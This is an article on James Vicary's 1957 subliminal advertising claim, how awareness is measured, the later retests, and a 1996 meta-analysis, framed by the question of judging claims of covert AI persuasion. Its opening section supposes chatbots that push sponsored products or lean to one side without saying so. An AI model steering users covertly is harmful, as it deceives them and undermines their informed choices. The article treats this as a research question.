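# The 1957 subliminal advertising claim and how to judge claims of covert AI persuasion

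## What counts as hidden influence and how it is measured

Covert influence is an attempt to change someone's views or choices when that person is unaware of the attempt, its aim or its effect. The best-known case dates from 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary claimed that messages flashed too fast to see had raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. Psychologists have since spent decades testing whether people respond to things they cannot consciously see. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI), for instance about chatbots that push sponsored products or argue for a position without saying so. A claim that a message steers people without their knowledge can therefore mean different things, depending on what they are unaware of.

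### Three things that can be hidden

The stimulus can be hidden if a word, image or sound is so brief or faint that the person cannot consciously identify it. The intent can be hidden, as when someone reads every word of a message without knowing who wants what from them. The effect can be hidden if the person's opinion or choice changes but they don't notice the change or they attribute it to something else.

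| Case | Stimulus | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word flashed on a screen for a few milliseconds | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, if there is one |
| A recommendation by a reviewer who does not disclose a payment | In plain sight | Hidden | Often plain: the buyer knows the review tipped the choice |
| An AI assistant whose answers lean to one side | In plain sight | Hidden, or absent if the lean is an accident of training | Easily missed |

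Each column needs its own awareness measure, the test or question a study uses to establish what participants noticed. A chatbot's users see its text, so no flash experiment is needed to establish that. Noticing that the text favored one side is separate from noticing that their own views changed, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the other.

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that defining manipulation as hidden influence is of little use until the definition specifies what is hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the influence came about. If it means how the influence came about, any influence from an AI system would count as manipulative unless someone had declared its origin, and the definition would cover a great deal of harmless text.

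### Two thresholds for an unseen stimulus

Psychologists usually call a stimulus subliminal if the person cannot say what it was, a standard known as the subjective threshold. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) notes that a stimulus can meet this standard even if the person notices that something appeared. Under the objective threshold, the participant must choose, for example, which of two words was on the screen, and counts as unaware only if the answers are no better than chance, about 50 right out of 100.

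People's reports of awareness can disagree with their performance on a test. In 1884 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger, and the participants judged better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces the debate that followed. In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that such reports may show only how cautious people are, because someone who half-glimpsed a word but doubts it will say they saw nothing. Many researchers then moved to the objective threshold, which has the opposite weakness, since a correct guess might itself come from unconscious perception. Researchers can therefore take the same above-chance score as proof either of awareness or of perception without it.

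Researchers still disagree about whether the two thresholds differ. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau asked people how confident they were in their judgements of masked images, using a procedure designed to remove the caution problem. They found no evidence of unconscious perception, and the two thresholds were effectively the same. According to Jimenez and colleagues, other experimenters report above-chance discrimination of stimuli that participants rated invisible, and there is evidence for gaps between the thresholds in both directions.

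Even the word "subliminal" has critics. Greenwald and Draine (1994), in *Do Subliminal Stimuli Enter the Mind Unnoticed?*, object that it implies a fixed threshold in the mind, a theory that later work on signal detection had made obsolete, and they offer "marginally perceptible" as a more neutral term. ("Subliminal learning", in which one AI model picks up traits from another through training data that look unrelated, is a different subject, since no person is the target.)

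### The polygon experiment

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, showed 24 participants ten irregular eight-sided polygons five times each, in dimmed light and for one millisecond at a time. In pilot tests, recognition had fallen to chance under these conditions. The participants then saw ten pairs of shapes, each with one old shape and one new, for a full second per pair. For each pair, they said which shape they liked better and which they had seen before.

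Participants picked out the old shape as the familiar one 48% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred it 60% of the time, 10 percentage points above chance. Sixteen of the 24 participants preferred the old shapes overall, while only five recognised them at better than chance. Confidence made no difference to recognition, and participants were right 45% of the time when they said they were sure which shape they had seen.

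The usual reading is that people can come to like a thing through exposures they never consciously registered, but awareness was tested only afterwards. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) argues that a later recognition test measures long-term memory, and only indirectly what the person was aware of at the time. Someone might glimpse a polygon, forget it and fail the test. The researchers therefore asked participants what they had seen after every exposure. Instead of flashing images very briefly, they showed a flickering pattern to one eye, which can keep an image shown to the other eye out of awareness. In their first experiment, with about a thousand students and a set of meaningless contours, liking rose slightly with exposure for contours the students saw and did not rise for contours they missed, but the difference between the two was too small to distinguish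 from chance. A second experiment, with faces, again produced the effect only when participants had been aware of what they were shown.

That weakens the 1980 result but does not overturn it. Researchers disagree about how much of a suppressed image the brain still processes, and the flicker may block more than a short flash does. The safest summary of Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's finding is that people preferred shapes they had been shown but could not afterwards pick out.

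### From perception to choice

Subliminal perception means only that the mind registers a subliminal stimulus. Epley and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which people identified a word such as "write" more quickly after a subliminal flash of the related word "pencil". Evidence of perception like this does not establish subliminal persuasion, which requires the stimulus to change a person's attitudes, choices or actions.

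Persuasion claims can also be weak, meaning that a hidden influence changes what someone thinks or feels, or strong, meaning that it changes what they choose. The polygon experiment supports the weak claim, because participants picked a shape only to show which one they liked, and the pick had no consequences. An advertiser needs the strong claim to be true. Getting people to like Pepsi a little more is not much use to the company if they keep buying something else, and social psychologists have long known that attitudes predict behaviour less well than one might expect.

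In 1999 Epley and colleagues found only a handful of experiments on behaviour. In one, the psychologist Steven Neuberg flashed words such as "cutthroat" and "adversary" before a game in which players either cooperate or compete. The words made players more competitive if they were already inclined to compete, but had no effect on cooperative players. Epley and colleagues found such results interesting but admitted that they fell short of the extraordinary evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and they drew no conclusion about advertising. They also pointed out that laboratory conditions are tightly controlled. Participants sit at a fixed distance from the screen and look at the right spot at the right moment, whereas a cinema audience does not.

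### What the numbers mean

Suppose 200 people rate a brand of tea from 0 to 100. Beforehand, researchers subliminally flash the brand's name to a random half and meaningless letters to the other half, the control group. Without the control group, the researchers couldn't tell whether an average rating of 54 was due to the flash or to people simply liking the tea.

Say the averages are 54 with the brand name and 50 without. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. The standard deviation measures that spread, and here it is 20. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

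d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, runs here from about −0.08 to 0.48. Because it includes zero, this is a null result, meaning the experimenter cannot distinguish the flash from no flash. This does not show that the flash has no effect, since the interval also includes effects as large as 0.48. With groups of 1,000, the same averages would give an interval of about 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes zero.

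A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 100 people per group, the tea experiment would miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

If the flash does nothing and twenty laboratories each run the 200-person version, about one of them will, by luck, get a difference large enough to pass the usual test of significance, which here takes a d of roughly 0.28. Publication bias occurs if a journal prints that result and the other nineteen go unpublished, so that readers see only evidence that the flash works. A meta-analysis, which pools the effect sizes of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones, will have the same bias if it includes only published results. Preregistration, where researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting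 data, at least leaves a record of the nineteen unpublished studies.

### Why a weak awareness measure flatters the claim

A study of hidden influence must show both an effect and evidence that nobody noticed the influence. The evidence that nobody noticed is nearly always a null result, which a weak test can easily produce. According to Greenwald and Draine, a researcher can at most say that awareness very probably lay within some range that includes zero, and this claim is impressive only if the range is narrow.

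Failing to find significant awareness often doesn't show that people were unaware. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) reports a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on a task in which people learn hidden regularities. None of the experiments found significant awareness, and the experimenters concluded that the learning was unconscious. When pooled, the data did show awareness (d = 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average power of the awareness tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would have missed real awareness four times out of five.

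Excluding the participants who noticed, a common remedy, does not fix this. Any single test contains error, so some of the people who remain were aware but scored badly on the awareness test. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance were modestly correlated. Their average performance score was 101, where zero would mean no effect. Those who scored at or below chance on awareness still averaged 64. An experimenter would have reported a sizable unconscious effect, though the selection alone produced this pattern.

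Whether a study detects awareness also depends on the statistical test. Most tests look at the group's average, so people who score well below chance, perhaps because they mixed up the response buttons, can cancel out people who score well above it. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests of whether every participant is at chance, and reanalyses 79 effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing. All the tests compared agreed on 61 effects. Only the new tests detected awareness in six of the others, but they missed it in three cases where two of the standard tests found it, so they improve detection modestly.

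These problems also arise outside studies of subliminal flashes. A researcher who asks only one vague question at the end of a chat with an AI system will miss people who became suspicious during the chat and count them as deceived.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Many people would say that manipulation is hidden influence by definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend a version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, arguing that to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting their weak points as a decision-maker. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, both happen in the open, so a person who knows about them can take them into account.

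In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk answers with counterexamples from other philosophers. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. An employee competing for a promotion openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. Neither the father nor the employee hides anything, yet both seem manipulative. Klenk later added the example of websites that make cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, fully aware of what the company is doing.

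Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it isn't true of the employee in the story, who makes no secret of the plan. Klenk also worries that if exposure is enough to end manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train victims to be more watchful, when regulators might do better to restrain the manipulator. Klenk proposes defining manipulation as influence that someone chooses because it works, without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the other person.

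Covert influence and manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same. A study can show that people failed to notice an influence without establishing whether it wronged them, and an influence can remain manipulative after a label discloses it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, quote the hidden-influence definition with approval and mention Klenk's objection in a footnote. Under their own working definition, manipulative AI output must exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, but nothing needs to be hidden.

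## Vicary's cinema experiment and the tests that followed

James Vicary made a claim of the strong kind, that a message nobody could see had changed what people bought. He announced it in New York on 12 September 1957, at a press conference for a new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company. He said that for six weeks a special projector in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed a message over the film every five seconds, urging the audience either to eat popcorn or to drink Coca-Cola. According to a report in the trade paper *Advertising Age*, quoted in Saegert's *Advertising, Subliminal*, Vicary also claimed that the flashes lasted as little as 1/3,000 of a second, some 45,000 people attended, and sales rose by 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

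The projector was a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a very brief, controlled time. Cecil Adams, in *Does subliminal advertising work?*, notes that the military had already used tachistoscopes in the Second World War to train soldiers to recognise enemy aircraft. The reporters in New York were also shown a Coca-Cola symbol on a screen for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds, according to the trade weekly Broadcasting Telecasting (1957).

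Later accounts differ on most of these details. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* and the Belgian psychologist Van Rillaer's *L'imposture de James Vicary sur le conditionnement subliminal* (2003) both give the length of the flashes as three milliseconds, which is nine times as long as 1/3,000 of a second, probably because somebody misread the fraction. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, dates the test to 1956, while Scientific American dates it to the summer of 1957. A BBC article, *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, attributes the large rise to Coca-Cola and the small one to popcorn. *Eat Popcorn The Current State of the Priming Train Wreck* gives the popcorn figure as 37%.

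Some of the confusion goes back to the first week. *Under the Threshold* (Radford, 2007) reprints the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, which reported a 57.7% rise in popcorn sales and an audience of exactly 45,699. The *Journal* also referred to "Hollywood's newest epics", in the plural, whereas nearly every modern retelling says the audience watched one film, *Picnic*. That title was added to the story only later, according to *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013), a review of Charles Acland's history of the subject. A written report of the experiment would easily settle these points.

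### What Vicary did not publish

There was no scientific report of Vicary's experiment. The social psychologist Pratkanis (1992) writes in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* that scientists who wanted to repeat the study had to rely on magazine articles, and that one of the most detailed appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pointed out that the results had been public for more than a year and pressed Vicary for the data and a proper description of the procedure, but it received neither.

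So nobody outside the company knew how much popcorn the cinema had sold before or during the test, and nobody could examine the projector or find out how bright the flashes were. Above all, nobody knew what sales figure the 57.5% rise was measured against. The *Journal* described the rise as "over the theater's usual sales", which suggests that Vicary compared the six weeks with some earlier period, but that period does not appear in any account. Saegert points out that there was also no unexposed control group, and lists what a fair comparison period would have had to match: the day of the week, the hour, the season, the weather, the kind of audience and the stock on hand.

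An invented example shows how much these things can matter. Suppose a cinema usually sells 6,000 tickets a week and one customer in five buys popcorn, which makes 1,200 boxes. Then the weather turns hot. (The teaching unit AEF's *"Subliminal" Advertising* sets the Fort Lee story on just such an afternoon, when a polio scare has made swimming pools seem dangerous and the cinema is a cool place to sit.) Attendance goes up by a quarter, to 7,500. The new film has a lot of eating in it and draws more teenagers, so the share of customers who buy popcorn goes from 20% to 25.2%:

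7,500 × 0.252 = 1,890 boxes

1,890 / 1,200 = 1.575

In this example, popcorn sales rise 57.5% without any subliminal messages. Coca-Cola sales can also rise without them. If 30% of the cinema's 6,000 weekly customers usually buy a Coca-Cola, it sells 1,800 cups a week. If attendance then rises to 7,500, but the stand runs out on the hottest evenings and only 28.35% of customers buy one, the cinema sells about 2,126 cups. That is 18.1% more than usual, although each customer has become *less* likely to buy one.

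Counting sales per ticket would remove the effect of the bigger crowd, but not the effects of the film or the teenagers. Vicary could have dealt with those by drawing lots each day to decide whether the projector would flash, then comparing sales on the two sets of days during the run of the same film. Six weeks would have given about 21 days of each. No account of the Fort Lee test mentions anything like this.

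Psychologists made some of these objections at the time. In 1958 McConnell, Cutler and McNeil of the University of Michigan reviewed the evidence in *American Psychologist*, and Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958) described their article that August. According to Van Rillaer, the three psychologists noted that Vicary had given no details of how the film was prepared and had not compared the technique across several films. *Picnic* also has many scenes of people eating, which were visible for much longer than 1/3,000 of a second and could by themselves have sent people to the popcorn stand.

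Saegert's more basic complaint is that Vicary's claim is unclear. It could mean that people who never bought refreshments started buying them, that regular customers bought more or bought the same amount sooner, or that Pepsi drinkers switched to Coke. A marketing department would want to know which, since each would call for a different use of the technique. Vicary also did not explain why, as Vokey remarks, the method worked so much better for popcorn than for Coca-Cola.

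### The business behind the announcement

The Subliminal Projection Company used the press conference to launch its service. Appel writes in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history published by the American Association of Advertising Agencies, that the publicity brought Vicary plenty of consulting income. By November a competitor in New Orleans, Experimental Films, was offering a similar technique and promising that it could also make television programmes seem better than they were.

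Television was the larger market, but it looked doubtful that the technique would work there. Engineers at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, told Broadcasting Telecasting that a television picture stayed on the screen for 1/30 of a second, about a hundred times longer than Vicary's flash, so viewers would probably notice a message even if they could not read it. Vicary replied that his company had found a way round the problem but declined to say what it was.

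The company was preparing a patent at the time, which was a good reason to keep details of the machine secret. It didn't justify withholding the popcorn sales records, which would have revealed nothing useful to a competitor. Nor would a patent have confirmed the sales figures. Another firm, Precon Process and Equipment, received a patent for a subliminal device in 1962. Vokey explains that the patent was granted because the device could insert hidden messages as described. The firm didn't have to show that the messages influenced anyone.

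### Why people believed it

Claims of subliminal influence predate Vicary. In 1900 the psychologist Knight Dunlap tested the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which angled lines at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. He projected the angles as shadows too faint to see and reported that they still changed people's judgements of length. Two other teams tried to reproduce the result within the decade and failed. Harry Hollingworth still presented it in a 1913 advertising textbook as a sign of what subliminal influence could do for advertisers. In 1931 his student Joseph Bressler found that the illusion became more likely as the angles came closer to being visible, so Dunlap's participants may have occasionally glimpsed them. Pratkanis, who recounts this history, sees the same pattern in 1957 and twice more since: a claim, failed attempts to repeat it, criticism from specialists,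 and continued public belief.

By 1957 Americans also had new reasons to think that advertisers could influence their minds. Vance Packard's best-seller *The Hidden Persuaders*, published that year, described how firms used psychology to find out what unconsciously motivated their customers. Vicary was one of the researchers Packard profiled. Elliston writes in *The Subliminal Scares* that, to gauge women's interest in goods, Vicary had measured how often they blinked while shopping. According to Van Rillaer, he said that baking a cake symbolized giving birth. A reader who had just finished Packard's book would have seen invisible popcorn advertisements as a natural next step.

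The Cold War added to the alarm. The Korean War had made "brainwashing" a familiar word, and people wrote to the government, worried that someone would use Vicary's projector to implant foreign ideologies. In the *Saturday Review*, the editor Norman Cousins asked why a device that could sell popcorn could not sell politicians or ruin a reputation, and proposed strapping it to the next nuclear bomb due for testing. *The Nation* called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun. The historical study *A virtual social H‐bomb* reviews the coverage of late 1957 and finds many of the reactions "wildly overblown".

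The exact figures probably helped, because a number like 57.5% sounds carefully measured. But dividing any two sales totals can produce a decimal, even if the totals come from different seasons. The *Journal*'s reporter had been fairly careful, writing that the events "reportedly occurred" and comparing them to a flying saucer story. A few weeks later, *Time* dropped the caution and reported that customers had "obediently" trooped to the lobby and bought 57.7% more popcorn.

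In May 1958 Ralph Haber, a researcher at Yale, found that about 42% of people had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those thought it ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme even if they knew it contained subliminal messages. Elliston reports that Haber concluded ordinary people were calmer about it than magazine writers. The belief that subliminal advertising worked lasted much longer than the alarm. By the early 1980s, according to Pratkanis, 81% of Americans in a survey had heard of it, and more than 68% of those, or at least 55% of everyone asked, thought it effective at selling products. Vicary was not solely responsible for this belief, because the writer Wilson Bryan Key had by then sold a great many books about sexual images supposedly hidden in advertisements.

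### The Washington demonstration

In January 1958 Vicary took the projector to Washington, hoping for permission to use it on television. The three big networks had already refused to carry subliminal advertising, and a longer debate about banning it was under way. Motion Picture Daily (1958) describes two showings of about four minutes each, one for members of the FCC and Congress and the other for the press. "Eat popcorn" appeared for a twentieth of a second every five seconds. The picture then went dark and the words appeared visibly to show the audience what it had missed. Vicary's company then did the same with "fight polio".

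Nobody saw a flash, which is a little surprising because a twentieth of a second is 150 times as long as the flashes Vicary had described in September. In a similar test decades later, Messaris laid Vicary's two slogans over a clip from *Picnic* for 1/30 of a second each, and viewers could easily tell something was there. The difference is probably due to brightness, since a faint overlay can go unnoticed for much longer than a strong one. A bright flash can also be visible even when it is very short. People notice a camera's flash, which can last only about a third of a millisecond. This is a problem for Vokey's argument that flashes of that length are so far below the threshold of perception that they could have had no effect at all. Without knowing how bright the Fort Lee messages were, one cannot say whether the audience's eyes picked up anything.

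Nobody had arranged to measure what the audience did after the showing, so it was not an experiment. Senator Charles Potter joked, "I think I want a hot dog." An FCC commissioner told the press, "I refuse to get excited about it—I don't think it works."

By then Vicary was making more modest claims. He told the officials that the technique was "a very weak persuader", and he had already told Broadcasting Telecasting that it could reach only viewers who were psychologically receptive. He also proposed that stations announce the messages before and after any programme that used them, and show them once in visible form. Viewers would then have known the intent of the messages, even though the messages were hidden during the programme. This was a sensible position to take with regulators, but it was hard to reconcile with his sales pitch, which claimed that the method had raised a cinema's popcorn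 sales by more than half in six weeks.

### The controlled retest

Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing firm, challenged Vicary to repeat the experiment under controlled conditions, with an independent research company supervising. Vicary did, and sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change.

This is the most direct test of the claim and also the worst documented. Pratkanis takes it from an article that the advertising man Walter Weir published in *Advertising Age* in 1984, about a quarter of a century after the event, and Vokey takes it from Pratkanis, so all three accounts rest on Weir's. All three omit the number of participants, the length of the test and how the researchers set up the comparison, so we cannot judge how small an effect the test could have detected. A rise of 57.5% would have been hard to miss in almost any test of reasonable length, but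 a rise of 3% would have been easy to miss.

Neither Vicary's result nor the failed attempt to repeat it was published, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the first for that reason and rely heavily on the second. The retest deserves some weight, mainly because it agrees with two later tests that we know more about.

### "Phone now"

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran one of them early in 1958, during *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night programme. It flashed the words "Phone now" 352 times. Telephone use did not go up, and nobody called the station. Close to 500 viewers then wrote in to guess what the message had been, and none got it right.

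Almost half of the letter writers said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. Pratkanis suggests that they had wrongly guessed the message was about food or drink. This was the obvious guess, because Vicary's claim about popcorn had been in the news for months. If so, the story about subliminal advertising influenced these viewers more than the subliminal message did.

The letters fit this explanation but cannot prove it. People who write to a television station are not a random sample of its viewers. Like Vicary's, the experiment also lacked a control group, which here would have been people who watched an ordinary episode and then answered the same question. Such a group was needed because a fair number of people watching television on any Sunday evening would like something to eat.

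Retellings have changed the details of this story too. Vokey gives the message as "Call Now". Van Rillaer puts the programme on Saturday and the number of flashes at 325. In Cecil Adams's version, the station received thousands of letters reporting urges that ranged from fetching a beer to changing the channel. Adams says the show lasted half an hour, and 352 flashes in 1,800 seconds is one every 5.1 seconds, almost exactly the interval Vicary used. The figure of 325 therefore looks like 352 with two digits swapped.

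The broadcast has an obvious weakness as a test of persuasion because "Phone now" does not tell anyone whom to phone or why. An advertiser would reply that people in a cinema lobby already want popcorn somewhat, while few people have any desire to make an unspecified telephone call. Total telephone traffic would also have hidden a small increase in calls by viewers, since most people using the telephone that evening were presumably not watching *Close-Up*. The broadcast is still evidence against the frightening version of the claim, in which an invisible command makes people obey.

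### The Indiana television test

The psychologists' objections and the Canadian broadcast left open the possibility that subliminal advertising worked, but less dramatically than Vicary had said. DeFleur and Petranoff, of Indiana University, came closer to settling the question with an experiment published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1959, which Van Rillaer summarises. A television station in Indianapolis advertised a food product subliminally for one week. In another week it ran ordinary commercials for the product, designed to attract as much attention as possible.

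Sales rose by a statistically insignificant 1% from their usual level in the week of subliminal advertising, and by 282% in the week of ordinary commercials.

The second figure helps explain the first. On its own, a 1% rise might mean that subliminal messages do nothing, but it might also mean that few people were watching, that the shops had run out, or that nobody in Indianapolis wanted the product. The ordinary commercials rule out most of these other explanations. They ran on the same station in the same city, and people bought the product, so the test could detect an effect of advertising when there was one. Neither the retest nor the Canadian broadcast had a check of this kind.

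The comparison is also the one that matters commercially, because an advertiser with a minute of airtime can show a message people can see instead of a hidden one. Messaris is nearly right that research on subliminal advertising never made this comparison. DeFleur and Petranoff did compare hidden and visible messages, but their visible messages were commercials built to catch the eye, not the same words shown for longer. A sceptic named Dr. Fink had seen the problem in 1957, observing in Broadcasting Telecasting that advertisers had struggled for years to make people notice brief glimpses of brand names on billboards and in shop windows, and that somebody was now offering them expensive equipment to keep people from noticing.

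The test covered only two weeks in one city, which limits what it can establish. The weeks differed in other ways besides the advertising, though those differences were unlikely to nearly quadruple the sales of a food product. Normal variation in sales could easily have hidden a real subliminal effect of a few per cent. The television equipment of the day also could not show an image for as little as 1/3,000 of a second, so this was a test of subliminal advertising in general and not of Vicary's projector. Later researchers investigated small effects by running laboratory experiments and pooling the results.

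### What Vicary admitted in 1962

By 1962 the Subliminal Projection Company had closed and Vicary was working for Dun & Bradstreet, the business information firm. In an interview that year, he told *Advertising Age* that all he had accomplished was "to put a new word into common usage", and that someone who chose product names for a living should have had his head examined for picking "subliminal".

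Pratkanis prints the longest extract from the interview. In it Vicary says that the company had done only the research it needed to file for a patent, that he had held only a minor interest in the company, and that he had a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful". He adds that what they had should not have been used for promotion. He also used the word "gimmick", which referred to the invention according to Cecil Adams and to the experiment according to Scientific American.

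This admission is damaging because Vicary himself withdraws the evidence for his claim. But he does not say in these passages that he made up the figures or that no test took place.

Many later writers say that Vicary admitted to fabricating the study. Pratkanis writes that he announced in the interview that he had made it up to win customers for a failing business. Vokey writes that Vicary admitted to having "made the whole thing up", but quotes milder words as proof. Appel writes that Vicary changed his story several times before confessing that he had fabricated the results. Van Rillaer calls the research an invention, citing Weir's 1984 article and one by Stuart Rogers in *Public Relations Quarterly* (winter 1992–93) rather than the interview. The BBC article is more restrained. In the passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015), Vicary confesses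 that he hadn't done enough research to go public and regrets the whole business.

A reasonable argument supports the stronger reading. Vicary had announced a test with 45,699 people over six weeks, which nobody would ordinarily call a small amount of data. If he was telling the truth in 1962, the experiment he described in 1957 had not happened, or at least not on that scale. Pratkanis argues roughly this and acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Acland, the historian whose book Messaris reviews, suspects that the audience figure was a "wild estimate".

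The remark can also be read less harshly. Even if 45,699 people did sit through the flashes, the experiment took place in one cinema over a single six-week period, which Vicary compared with the cinema's usual trade. That provides only one comparison for judging whether the flashes worked, however many people bought tickets. After five years of listening to critics, a market researcher might well have come to see such data as too small to be meaningful. Vicary's words allow this reading, but there is no way of knowing whether he meant it.

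The other evidence, about the cinema itself, is contradictory. According to the BBC article, the manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had had no impact, which would mean that an experiment took place. According to Business Insider, someone eventually drove to Fort Lee and found that the manager had never heard of Vicary and had never installed a tachistoscope, and that the cinema was too small for the audience Vicary had claimed. Unless these were two different managers, at least one of the stories is wrong. The BBC's is better sourced, because it names a trade paper that was covering Vicary at the time, while Business Insider's gives no name or date.

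The point about the cinema's size can be roughly checked. An audience of 45,699 over 42 days is about 1,090 a day. With three showings a day, a 500-seat cinema would have had to be almost three-quarters full for six weeks, which would be remarkable for a suburban cinema but not impossible. With 1,000 seats, that attendance would be unremarkable. Business Insider does not give the number of seats. Even if the cinema was too small, that would show only that Vicary exaggerated the audience, which he could have done whether or not he ran a test.

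So it remains uncertain whether anyone ever flashed "Eat popcorn" at an audience in Fort Lee. This doesn't affect the question of whether subliminal advertising works, because a test without records provides no more evidence than a test that never took place. But it does affect what one can fairly say about Vicary. There is good evidence that he admitted his data were too few to mean anything. He may also have confessed to inventing the experiment, but the writers who say so do not quote him saying it.

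## The 1996 meta-analysis of subliminal advertising and consumer choice

Researchers kept testing subliminal advertising after Vicary, often on a few dozen people at a time. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, was the first to pool their results. Epley and colleagues cite the paper among works that found no good evidence for subliminal advertising, while Blackwell and Halasz take it as weak support. Both readings have some basis, because Trappey reports two pooled effects, one almost exactly zero and the other small but distinguishable from zero.

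### What reviewers thought before 1996

Trappey counted nine earlier narrative reviews, which assess studies without pooling their numerical results. Five concluded that subliminal advertising was ineffective, and four concluded that it was effective. At a congressional hearing in 1984, an official from the FCC's Mass Media Bureau doubted that the technique worked, while three other witnesses cited studies as evidence that it did.

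The favourable side was weaker than a count of five to four suggests. In 1979 Joel Saegert wrote that subliminal messages could influence some behaviour if they appealed to an unconscious wish, but by 1987 he was arguing against applying that research to advertising. Ascroft, Clarke and Crane urged their colleagues in 1988 to "dust off the tachistoscopes", and Clarke had co-written one of the experiments that reported a success. In *Subliminal advertising and the psychology of processing unconscious stimuli* (1994), Theus recommended more research, especially on social marketing, which uses advertising methods for causes such as public health. But according to Trappey, Theus found little influence on choice and thought only that specialists might make the technique work on attitudes or preferences.

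The psychologist Timothy Moore was among the firmest sceptics. Brannon and Brock's *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy* summarises his 1982 argument that a subliminal message is usually too weak to register, that stronger sights and sounds drown it out if it does, and that people can resist it anyway. The last reason is the least secure. As Saegert pointed out, the public feared these messages because it assumed that people cannot resist what they haven't noticed. After another review, Moore concluded in *The case against subliminal manipulation* (1988) that there was still no evidence that such messages influence motivation or complex behaviour. That year, Pratkanis and Greenwald's *Recent perspectives on unconscious processing* described the cycle of claims and failed replications that Pratkanis later traced back to Dunlap's 1900 experiment.

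Moore also complained that experimenters were careless about visibility. Some messages might be partly visible to some participants, and others too faint to affect anyone. Brannon and Brock compare the problem to adding enough vodka to a glass of tonic water to make someone worse at a video game, but too little for them to taste. Few experiments had got the level of visibility right, so the null results were less informative than they looked.

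### Which experiments counted

Trappey objected that the narrative reviews took too little account of how many people each study had tested and how large its effect was, both of which a meta-analysis uses. Trappey included only studies that tested the strong claim, that subliminal advertising affects choice, because marketers ultimately judge advertising by sales.

Trappey excluded studies of psychiatric patients or pathological behaviour, studies unrelated to consumers or advertising, and studies that did not combine the subliminal stimulus with something visible. Trappey also excluded studies that did not measure choice or did not report a test of statistical significance.

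Trappey excluded Vicary's cinema test and the 1959 Indiana television test because there were no statistics from which to compute an effect size. According to Trappey, these were the only two studies that had tried to influence consumers in the marketplace, so the meta-analysis contains no sales figures from a cinema or a shop. Trappey also excluded some well-known laboratory work, including one of two experiments that Del Hawkins published in 1970. The meta-analysis includes Hawkins's experiment on choosing a perfume but not the one on thirst.

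That left 23 effect sizes from nine articles:

| What people judged | Year | Times shown | People per result | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef sandwich | 1959 | 137 | 105 | 0.25 |
| Wonder Rice | 1959 | 180 | 38 | 0.20 |
| Perfume | 1970 | 35 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Nestlé's chocolate | 1975 | 100 | 37 | 0.41 |
| Two detergents | 1985 | 5 | 30 and 32 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Marlboro cigarettes | 1985 | 1 | 99 | 0.03 |
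| Chivas Regal whisky | 1985 | 1 | 355 | −0.29 |
| Advertisements for a camera, beer, cheese and a pen | 1987 | 1 | 425 | 0.09, −0.31, −0.41 and 0.22 |
| Pretzels, cheese curls, cheese, popcorn and apples (two results each) | 1981 | 1 | 106 | 0.00 to 0.41 |
| Golden Delights candy | 1986 | 1 | 89 | 0.11 |

### Two pooled results

Trappey computed each effect size in the usual way and corrected it for small samples, which takes about 4% off the figure for the 20-person perfume study. The pooled effect is a weighted average:

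pooled d = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/vᵢ

dᵢ is the effect size of one result and vᵢ is its variance, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. If a study has two groups of equal size and the effect is small, the variance is roughly 4 divided by the total number of people. A result from 400 people therefore gets about ten times the weight of a result from 40.

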